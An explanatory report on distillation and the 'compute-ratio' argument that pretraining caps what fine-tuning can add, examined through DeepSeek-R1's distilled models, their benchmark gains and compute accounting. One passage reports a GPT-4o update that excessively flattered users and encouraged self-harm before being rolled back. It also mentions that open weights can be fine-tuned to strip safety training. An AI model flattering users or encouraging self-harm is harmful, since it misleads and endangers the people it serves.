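# Distillation from stronger models and the compute-ratio test of a base model's ceiling

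## What is the compute-ratio test, and why does distillation trouble it?

The compute-ratio test is a way to judge how much an AI model could improve with further training after its release. It compares the computation used for the later training with the computation used for the original training. The reasoning is that if the later amount is a tiny fraction of the original, the original training has already settled roughly how good the model can get. Parts of this reasoning appear in work on scaling, fine-tuning and regulation more often than the whole is stated as a single rule. Distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another (usually stronger) model, is a problem for the test because it can produce large gains from very short training runs.

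### Base models, fine-tuning and open weights

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining is the first and usually by far the largest training run. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens and adjusts the weights so that it predicts each next token better. The result is the base model. Any later training that changes the weights is fine-tuning. A developer may fine-tune on worked examples or use reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model's own attempts, for instance when its final answer to a maths problem is correct. Companies often also release a version of the base model that is already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and some later developers start their own training from that version instead.

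Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call a model open-weight if the public can download its parameters. They also point out that a company can release a closed model's parameters later but cannot take them back once they are public. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

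So an assessor evaluating an open-weight model before release must consider more than its current behavior, because people who download it can undo its safety training or, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns, fine-tune it to perform better at harmful tasks. Tse and colleagues therefore want assessors to ask what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights by fine-tuning. OpenAI researchers tried a version of this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning gpt-oss for harmful uses. Its performance improved, especially in biology, but on average it remained below that of o3, a closed OpenAI model.

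An experiment like that covers only the methods and data that the experimenters had in 2025, but the weights will still be in circulation when better ones exist. Much of the compute-ratio test's appeal is that a bound that depended only on compute would not require the assessor to predict those improvements.

### How to count the compute

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, added up over the whole run. (The speed of a chip, in operations per second, is a different quantity with a confusingly similar name.) Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive the usual shortcut. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and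 this costs about twice as much as the forward pass. The reason, in the derivation given by How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, is that every matrix multiplication on the way forward calls for two on the way back: one gives the gradient for the weights, and the other gives the gradient that earlier layers need. Generating text takes only forward passes. Hence the two rules:

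- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
- generation compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

If the developer goes through the same data several times, the tokens count once for each pass. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. For these models, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the counting guide for the research group's model database, counts only the parameters that are active on a given token.

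Suppose a base model has 10 billion parameters and was pretrained on 10 trillion tokens. Someone then fine-tunes it on 1 billion tokens of text written by a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the base model | 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ | 6 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning it | 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Writing the fine-tuning text | 2 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁹ |

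The compute ratio is fine-tuning compute divided by the base model's pretraining compute, here 0.01%. When someone fine-tunes all of a model on a fixed set of text, the factor of 6 and the parameter count cancel, so the ratio is fine-tuning tokens divided by pretraining tokens. The ratio does not include the third row.

These are approximations because the shortcut leaves out some of the compute used for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The omitted part grows with the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model puts it at about T/8D times the rest of the compute, where T is the length in tokens and D is the width of the model's internal representation. For a model with a width of 4,608, the omitted compute equals the rest at about 37,000 tokens. It is negligible for a short answer, but not for the longest reasoning traces, the written steps that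 some models produce before they answer.

### The test as an argument

Set out in steps, the test runs like this:

1. What a model gains from training grows with the compute that goes into the training.
2. Fine-tuning uses a small fraction of the compute that pretraining used.
3. So fine-tuning adds little to what pretraining gave the model.
4. So pretraining sets the model's capability ceiling, the highest ability that fine-tuning could bring out of it or add to it.

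For the conclusion to follow, the first premise must be that a FLOP of fine-tuning improves a model about as much as a FLOP of pretraining, or at least not thousands of times more. The weaker claim that more compute helps is not enough.

Scaling laws are the best reason to believe something like this. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls as a power law in compute when the developer divides the compute well between model size and data. Their exponent is about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11% reduction. By the same formula, the extra 0.01% of compute in the example above would lower the loss by about five parts in a million if fine-tuning were merely a little more pretraining. Fine-tuning would not be worth doing if that were the right way to look at it.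 But the law describes training from scratch on a broad body of text, and it doesn't account for a fine-tuner's choice of text.

The second premise has had better support. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) advise regulators who set compute limits to measure the large pretraining run and leave out fine-tuning. They argue that the known scaling laws describe pretraining, that fine-tuning uses much less compute, and that downstream developers fine-tune the same model so often that re-measuring it each time would be impractical. They estimate that fine-tuning usually uses around 1% of pretraining compute. The most they knew of was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model at about 200%. Those figures may become outdated. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which fits scaling laws to both stages together, finds that RL's share of compute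 should increase with the total budget.

However, Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other enhancements after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so they want capability evaluations to include fine-tuning. These estimates are enough to refute the crude version of the test, which assumes that fine-tuning with 1% more compute improves a model only as much as 1% more training compute would.

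A defender can answer that such gains take little training because the model already had the ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, according to which fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and typically puts a thin "wrapper" around them. This is consistent with the mathematical model of training in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), in which RL converges exponentially faster the better the model being trained already was at the relevant skill. The scaling study of RL just mentioned also found that checkpoints with a lower pretraining loss had higher estimated plateaus under RL. On this view, fine-tuning may raise scores a great deal, but only up to a level that pretraining fixed.

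The broadest evidence for such a level comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They gathered scores for about 7,000 models, most of them fine-tuned, and paired each score with the pretraining compute of the underlying base model. For each benchmark, they estimated a boundary, the score that 98% of models with a given pretraining compute do not exceed. They then tested boundaries fitted to one period's models on the next period's. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models within the boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On those benchmarks, pretraining compute predicted how far other people's fine-tuning would get, even as methods changed. On hard competition mathematics it did not, and the boundary kept rising. Base models also started well below the boundary in mathematics, whereas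 they were already close to it on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge-heavy test. The study counts only the base model's pretraining compute, so if a model owed its score partly to a stronger teacher, the teacher's compute would not be included.

### Telling "brings out" from "adds"

The defender's answer depends on the difference between gaining a new ability and doing reliably what the base model did once in a while. Either could raise a fine-tuned model's score on an ordinary test, so researchers try to separate them with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k at large k to measure which problems a model can solve at all.

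Suppose a base model makes four attempts at each of three problems, solving A four times, B once and C never. Its pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, is (1 + ¼ + 0)/3, or about 42%. Its pass@4 is 67%, because it solves two of the three problems at least once. If fine-tuning makes it solve B every time, pass@1 rises to 67%, a big improvement for users, but pass@4 stays the same. If the fine-tuned model also solves C in one attempt out of four, pass@4 rises to 100%, which is the kind of change that would be evidence against a ceiling.

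The measure is imperfect because a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and given an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would produce a correct solution. Yue and colleagues address this by limiting k to practical sizes, up to about a thousand, and by checking some of the written solutions by hand.

### How distillation works

In distillation the stronger model is called the teacher and the model in training is the student. The oldest of the forms in use now has the student match the teacher's probabilities. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give 90% to "Canberra", 7% to "Sydney" and almost nothing to "banana". Ordinary training would tell the student only that "Canberra" is right. Distillation trains it towards the whole distribution, by minimising

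loss = −Σ q(a) log p(a),

where q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, p(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two distributions agree.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton et al., 2015) showed how much distillation can transmit, using a speech recognition model. Trained in the ordinary way on all the data, the model classified 58.9% of test frames (short slices of sound) correctly. With only 3% of the data, it classified 44.5% correctly. It reached 57.0% with the same 3% when its targets were probabilities from a model trained on the full set. The student almost closed the gap without training on the other 97% of the examples, because the teacher's probabilities carried information learned from them.

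Matching the teacher's probabilities requires access to them and, in the standard setup, a shared vocabulary. In a simpler form of distillation that needs only text, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict them token by token, as it would any other text. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces this form to a 2016 paper by Kim and Rush. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to make the small models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which beat the instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

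A student trained on a teacher's text practises continuing from the teacher's words, but in use it has to continue from its own. Once it has made a wrong step in a proof, the teacher's correct proof doesn't show it what to do next. In on-policy distillation, the student therefore writes the text itself, and the teacher scores each token. A common score is log(q/p), where q is the probability the teacher gives the token and p is the probability the student gave it. Training reinforces the token if the score is positive and discourages it if the score is negative. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares training on the teacher's text to watching a grandmaster play, in positions a novice rarely reaches, and on-policy distillation to having someone grade each of your own moves. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) reports that several earlier studies found on-policy distillation faster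 and more effective than training on the teacher's text.

The form of distillation makes fairly little difference to the compute ratio. In every form, the student's weight updates take about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The teacher is already trained, so the developer only has to run it forward to write the text or score it.

A student can thus learn, in a run that is tiny compared with its own pretraining, some of what its teacher learned using far more compute. The compute ratio does not count the teacher's compute. Either the ratio should include it, or the size of a fine-tuning run is not a good guide to what the run can add.

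## What did the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models gain?

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, together with six smaller models distilled from it. These six are a good first case to examine because they improved greatly after a short fine-tuning run, DeepSeek described the training data in some detail, and several other groups have since retested both the distilled models and the models they started from. Some newer small models score much higher. The second largest of the six averages about 57% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, whereas *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists three small open models from later that year at 85% to 92%.

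### Where the training data came from

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts base model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active per token. It applied RL directly to this model to produce R1-Zero, which solved hard problems but wrote messy traces that switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek then collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions and had people and DeepSeek-V3, the instruction-tuned version of the same base, rewrite them to be more readable. It fine-tuned V3-Base on the rewritten solutions and ran RL again, producing a model that the current version of *DeepSeek-R1* calls Dev2.

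Dev2 generated the reasoning samples by answering each question several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. A fixed rule could check many of them, for example by comparing a number with the known solution. For others, DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the response agreed with a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 samples. The students therefore trained only on the teacher's correct answers, and the reference answers used to select them added information that the teacher's unfiltered output would have lacked.

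Another 200,000 or so samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. Many came from the data that DeepSeek had already used to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3, and for some tasks DeepSeek-V3 wrote out a chain of reasoning before the answer. The full set has 804,745 samples:

| Domain | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% |
| Science | 10,124 | 1% |
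| Logic | 10,395 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 22% |

DeepSeek fine-tuned the six models on 800,000 samples generated before R1 was finished. It also fine-tuned V3-Base on these samples, then ran a last round of RL to get R1. People usually say that the six models learned from R1, and the paper itself attributes the samples to R1 in one place, but this isn't strictly accurate.

### The six students and their scores

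The starting models came from two open-weight families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Two were base models specialised in mathematics (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B), three were general base models, and one, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, was already instruction-tuned. DeepSeek trained each model for two to three epochs (passes through the data) on samples of up to 32,768 tokens.

DeepSeek did not apply RL to the students. It expected that doing so would improve them substantially, but left that to others. Results have been mixed. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports clear improvements on AIME from RL applied to the 7B and 14B students. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested several RL-trained versions of the 1.5B student and found that most were no better than the student itself, with one solid exception.

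DeepSeek tested the students on five benchmarks. AIME 2024 has 30 competition math problems, and MATH-500 has 500 easier ones. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. LiveCodeBench collects recent problems from programming contests. The Codeforces column gives a rating on the scale that the Codeforces contest site uses for human competitors. The other columns show pass@1 as a percentage.

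| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Student from Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Student from Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Student from Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
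| Student from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| Dev2 (wrote the reasoning samples) | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 1687 |
| R1 (finished model) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |

No student matched the finished R1 on any of the five benchmarks. The larger students came closer to Dev2. The 32B model was within two points of it on AIME and had about the same Codeforces rating, but trailed it by more than eight points on GPQA Diamond.

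The starting model also mattered a great deal. V3-Base scored 78.1% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on these samples and before the last round of RL, while the smallest student scored 28.9% after training on the same data. A defender of the ceiling can cite this gap, which shows that the data alone did not determine the result. But the models differed in both size and pretraining, so the gap cannot show which of these made the difference.

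### How far the students had come

Measuring what fine-tuning added requires the starting models' scores, which DeepSeek's results table does not include. It compares the students with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. Other papers provide most of the missing scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested both Qwen maths models. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the other three base models before training them with RL. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models from Nvidia, has figures for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

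The table below also shows the ordinary instruct version of each model where a score is available, because a raw base model can lose marks on problems it could have solved by continuing past the answer or ignoring the requested format. The instruct scores come from Hochlehnert and colleagues for the maths models, from *Llama-Nemotron* for the two Llamas and from *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) for Qwen2.5-32B.

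| Starting model | AIME 2024: base | AIME 2024: instruct | AIME 2024: distilled | MATH-500: base | MATH-500: instruct | MATH-500: distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3 | 12.0 | 28.9 | 51.7 | 74.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 | 15.7 | 55.5 | 64.3 | 82.9 | 92.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2 | 10.0 | 50.4 | 13.6 | 50.4 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.4 | – | 69.7 | 65.4 | – | 93.9 |
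| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5 | 13.3 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 81.6 | 94.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | – | 25.8 | 70.0 | – | 73.8 | 94.5 |

On AIME 2024, the students gained between 18 and 68 points over the models they started from. Qwen2.5-32B gained the most, going from solving about one problem in twenty to nearly three in four.

For the four base models with an instruct score, ordinary instruction tuning produced between half and 70% of the MATH-500 gain. That part probably has more to do with answering properly than with better mathematics, and it should not be credited to a strong reasoning teacher. On AIME, instruction tuning produced at most a fifth of the gain, and the 7B maths model scored lower after it. AIME is therefore the better benchmark for judging what distillation added.

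These gains are imprecise, mainly because researchers disagree about the base model's starting score. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 20.7% on AIME 2024, after tuning the sampling settings to suit it. Zeng and colleagues got 8.6%, averaged over 32 runs. Wu, Fu and colleagues got only 1.9% in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), probably in part because they sampled from all possible tokens, including unlikely ones. The 7B student therefore gained 35, 47 or 54 points, depending on the baseline. The 35-point gain is the safest to use, because the 20.7% score shows that the base model can do at least that well with suitable sampling settings.

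Chance is a smaller problem. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on such small tests have a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across runs. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested the 32B student repeatedly on AIME 2024, and some runs scored 60% while others scored 80%. But the average after 29 runs was 71.0%, close to the 72.6% that DeepSeek averaged over 64 attempts per problem. Noise of this size could reverse the order of the 14B, 32B and 70B students, but it could not produce a gain of 68 points.

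### Distillation against RL on the same base model

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well through RL, without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the starting point of the 32B student, with RL on mathematics, code and science questions for more than 10,000 steps. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of over five million attempts.

| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
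|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

RL produced about 62% of the AIME gain that distillation did, measured from the 4.5% that Zeng and colleagues found for the untouched model, and came within three points of distillation on MATH-500. Distillation was still clearly better on every test, with the largest margins on the competition problems and code.

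DeepSeek drew two conclusions. First, distilling a stronger model into a smaller one works very well, whereas a small model that relies on this kind of RL needs enormous computing power and may still perform worse. Second, although distillation is economical, going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale RL.

Other results support the first conclusion. DeepSeek's early attempts at RL on a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model did not meaningfully improve AIME scores. A later attempt on Qwen2-Math-7B, an older maths model, reached 22.3%. Using only about 8,000 training problems, Zeng and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 24.0%, less than half its distilled counterpart's score. *Llama-Nemotron* likewise reports that, in preliminary experiments, RL worked less well than distillation for its smaller models. However, none of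 these runs establishes the most that RL could do for a small model, and recipes have changed since.

The comparison is also lopsided, which matters for the compute-ratio test. The model trained by RL had to find good solutions by trial and error, while the distilled model copied solutions from Dev2, which had already gone through RL on a base model about twenty times the size. Distillation takes less compute when the teacher is already available.

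The second conclusion is a forecast that the experiment didn't test. The scores offer it limited support, since the students approached Dev2 and stayed below R1. But results from six students trained on a single set of samples cannot establish what a better teacher or a different method would do.

### How much of the gain is down to longer answers?

The students write much longer answers than ordinary chat models, and some of their advantage depends on this length. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, whereas GPT-4o's entire responses averaged 711. The students learned to imitate long traces like R1's. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the 1.5B and 7B students scored lower when allowed fewer tokens. They also had to limit the undistilled Qwen maths models to 4,096 tokens, against 32,768 for the students.

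*Llama-Nemotron* has the most telling figures. One of its models, LN-Super, is a smaller model derived from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and then fine-tuned partly on R1's traces. Its users can switch the long reasoning on or off with an instruction. After the fine-tuning, LN-Super scored 63.3% on AIME 2024 with reasoning on and 17.5% with it off, with identical weights. The model it came from scored 25.8%. So without the long reasoning there was no gain at all. (This isn't a pure test of length, because Nvidia had also trained the model to answer directly when reasoning was off.)

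Not every model would do as well if it were allowed to write more. GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 rose only from 9.3% to 13.4% when DeepSeek took a majority vote over 64 of its answers, which uses far more tokens than one long trace. And when the small models in DeepSeek's early RL experiments began to write longer answers, they tended to repeat themselves. The distilled models used the extra tokens to check steps and go back to try another approach. Fine-tuning gave them this ability, or at least made them use it reliably. Researchers use pass@k studies to try to find out whether the starting models already had it in some latent form.

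A student's 72.6% score depends on its budget of up to 32,768 tokens per answer as well as its weights. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for treating reasoning as a property of the whole inference system, including the prompt, sampling method and token budget, rather than of the weights alone. The compute ratio also leaves out the compute used to generate answers. If a fine-tuned model needs ten times as many tokens to reach its score, part of the compute has moved from training to use.

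### Had the students seen the problems before?

If AIME 2024 problems had leaked into the training data, the distilled models might have been reproducing memorized answers. DeepSeek took its mathematics samples only from competitions held before 2023 and removed any text that shared a sequence of ten words or word-pieces with a test question or its solution. DeepSeek acknowledges that this filter cannot catch paraphrases.

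Later competitions offer a better check, since no one could have trained on problems that had not been written. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, after DeepSeek had released the students. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested both maths models and their distilled versions on it under the same conditions as on AIME 2024:

| Starting model | AIME 2024: before → after | Gain | AIME 2025: before → after | Gain |
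|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3 → 28.7 | 17.4 | 5.7 → 22.3 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 52.3 | 31.6 | 8.7 → 39.0 | 30.3 |

Scores were lower on the newer test, but they were also lower for the models before distillation, and the gains hardly changed. *Llama-Nemotron* reports an even larger gain for the 70B student on AIME 2025, from 6.7% to 55.0%. Wu and colleagues tested the 7B student on AIME 2026, where it solved 43.1% of the problems, compared with 46.5% on AIME 2024 in the same set-up. Their very low score for the starting model makes their estimate of the gain unreliable, but it doesn't affect the student's score. Leaked test problems can explain at most a small part of the students' gains.

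### Are the benchmarks too narrow?

A more serious limitation is that three quarters of the samples were mathematics or code, and four of the five benchmarks test the same subjects. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, had uneven results. It scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, and 83.9% on MATH-500, compared with 74.6%. But it scored only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o, and about half as much as GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench.

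The 70B student is easier to compare with its starting model outside mathematics, because that model was already instruction-tuned and could be tested on the same benchmarks. According to *Llama-Nemotron*, its GPQA Diamond score rose from 50.5% to 65.2%. That is a third of its AIME gain, but still a lot given that science questions made up about 1% of the samples. It improved a little at calling software tools. Its score fell from 92.1% to 85.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its answer, and from 72.9% to 65.4% on Arena Hard, which approximates what people prefer in a conversation.

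The distilled models improved a lot at problems that benefit from long, careful working, especially where a computer can check the answer, but they did not improve at every kind of task. This result counts against a ceiling that is supposed to hold for every ability, because one clear exception is enough. It is weak evidence about abilities that depend on knowing more facts or on judgement that no simple rule can score.

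## How large is the fine-tuning run once the teacher is counted?

The fine-tuning that improved the students took less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain their base models. But this compute ratio leaves out the teacher. An article by Epoch AI and AI policy writers from Google DeepMind lists three places where distillation uses compute: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce its outputs. DeepSeek has disclosed enough about R1 to estimate all three roughly.

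DeepSeek published token counts and GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour), but no FLOP totals. The totals and ratios below are therefore this report's own estimates, calculated from DeepSeek's figures using the usual rules of 6 FLOP per parameter per token for training and 2 for generating.

### Fine-tuning the student

The 32B student is the most useful example because DeepSeek also trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with RL. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the 804,745 training samples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.31 billion. Mathematics supplied 56% of the tokens and code 36%. General samples were 22% of the dataset but, because they were short, only 6% of the tokens.

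Two inputs do not come from DeepSeek and are assumptions: that Qwen2.5-32B has 32.5 billion parameters, and that Alibaba pretrained it on 18 trillion tokens. On those figures:

- pretraining: 6 × (3.25 × 10¹⁰) × (1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- one epoch of fine-tuning: 6 × (3.25 × 10¹⁰) × (4.31 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP
- two to three epochs: 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

The compute ratio is 0.05% to 0.07%. It depends on the assumed number of pretraining tokens but not on the parameter count. Attention would add roughly 15% for samples of this length, which is too little to matter.

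### Writing the samples

Dev2, the model that wrote the reasoning samples, has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters per token. Generating 4.31 billion tokens with it takes 2 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (4.31 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

This is a minimum, since it leaves out the answers that DeepSeek discarded and the use of DeepSeek-V3 as a judge. The attention mechanism in these models is unusually expensive, too. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that with about 4,000 tokens of context it doubles the compute needed to generate each token. (One thing pulls the other way. DeepSeek reused some of the general samples from earlier work, but leaving out all the general samples would lower the minimum by only 6%.)

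For a maximum, there are the 5,000 GPU hours that DeepSeek reports for creating its fine-tuning data. Converting hours into FLOP requires the top speed of the chip, Nvidia's H800. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, report that DeepSeek-V3's training ran at 432 trillion operations per second on each chip, and that this was 43.73% of the peak. The peak is therefore about 988 trillion, and 5,000 hours at that speed would be:

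5,000 × 3,600 × (9.88 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.8 × 10²² FLOP.

No real job runs at the peak, and generating text usually falls further short of it than training does. But the figure assumes 16-bit arithmetic. The H800 can work about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, so the theoretical limit would be higher for a job that used them throughout.

Sampling compute is thus between 3.2 × 10²⁰ and 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. Adding it to the 32B student's fine-tuning compute raises the ratio only to between 0.06% and 0.6%.

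### Training the teacher

DeepSeek reports 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero and 41,000 for the later stages of R1. Adding the 5,000 hours for data brings the total to 147,000. At peak speed, those hours would be 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 15% of Qwen2.5-32B's pretraining compute. The true figure must be lower, because the chips did not run at peak speed and some of the 41,000 hours went into the last round of RL, which came after the students' data was generated.

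All of this training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens, so pretraining took 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Two other estimates come close to this. Zhao and colleagues put training compute at 250 billion FLOP per token, including attention, which gives 3.7 × 10²⁴. The technical report's 2.664 million GPU hours for pretraining give the same total at the 385 trillion useful operations per second per GPU that Zhao and colleagues measured, excluding the redundant part of attention. The pretraining figure is therefore much firmer than the one for R1's later training.

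The table adds these amounts one stage at a time, for the 32B student and for the smallest and largest of the six. Each percentage is the running total divided by the pretraining compute of the model the student started from.

| Compute included | 1.5B student | 32B student | 70B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model's pretraining, in FLOP (the divisor) | 1.6 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
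| Student-side compute only | 0.05–0.07% | 0.05–0.07% | 0.06–0.09% |
| Plus sampling compute | 0.2–11% | 0.06–0.6% | 0.06–0.4% |
| Plus R1's other post-training | up to 320% | up to 15% | up to 8% |
| Plus DeepSeek-V3's pretraining | 2,000–2,400% | 94–109% | 52–61% |

The low ends assume two epochs and only the tokens that DeepSeek kept, and the high ends assume three epochs and chips running at their peak. The 1.5B column assumes 18 trillion pretraining tokens, as for the 32B model. If Alibaba used more text to specialise the 1.5B model in mathematics, the percentages in that column should be slightly lower. The 70B column assumes 15 trillion tokens for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This agrees with Epoch AI's remark that Llama 3 70B and its later versions took about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.

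Student-side ratios are nearly identical because all the students trained on the same text. Including the teacher's compute makes the ratios differ by a factor of about 40, because that compute is the same for every student while their pretraining compute varies widely. For the 1.5B student, generating the samples took more compute than training on them for three epochs, even without counting the samples DeepSeek discarded.

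The 1.5B student has by far the highest lineage ratio of the three but gained the least on AIME 2024. Although the full count shows that a great deal of compute went into the samples, it would be a poor predictor of how much a particular student gains from them.

DeepSeek-V3's pretraining makes up at least 86% of the lineage compute in every column. The last row therefore depends mainly on whether that pretraining run is counted, and the uncertainty about epochs, discarded samples and chip speed changes it little.

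### Why Epoch AI's estimate for R1-Zero was higher

Soon after R1's release, before DeepSeek disclosed its GPU hours, Epoch AI estimated that the RL that produced R1-Zero took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. The later article with Google DeepMind's writers repeats the one-fifth figure. If the disclosed 101,000 GPU hours are correct, that figure is too high, because those hours allow at most 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP at peak 16-bit speed and 1.6 × 10²³ at the speed DeepSeek achieved in pretraining.

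The original calculation makes it easy to find the cause. It multiplied 8,000 training steps by 65,536 outputs per step, 4,000 tokens per output, 37 billion active parameters, and 8 FLOP per parameter per token (4 for generating the token with the expensive attention, and 4 for the backward pass). Epoch AI took the number of outputs per step from an earlier DeepSeek paper and called it the biggest source of uncertainty in the estimate. DeepSeek has since given the number as 512, which is 128 times smaller, and the number of steps as 10,400. With those two corrections the formula gives:

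10,400 × 512 × 4,000 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × 8 ≈ 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

That is 0.2% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. The least certain input is now the average output length. Epoch AI inferred an average of 4,000 tokens from a graph that covered about 8,000 steps, but at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and outputs then became much longer. Even if every output had reached the maximum, the RL would have used only a few percent as much compute as pretraining.

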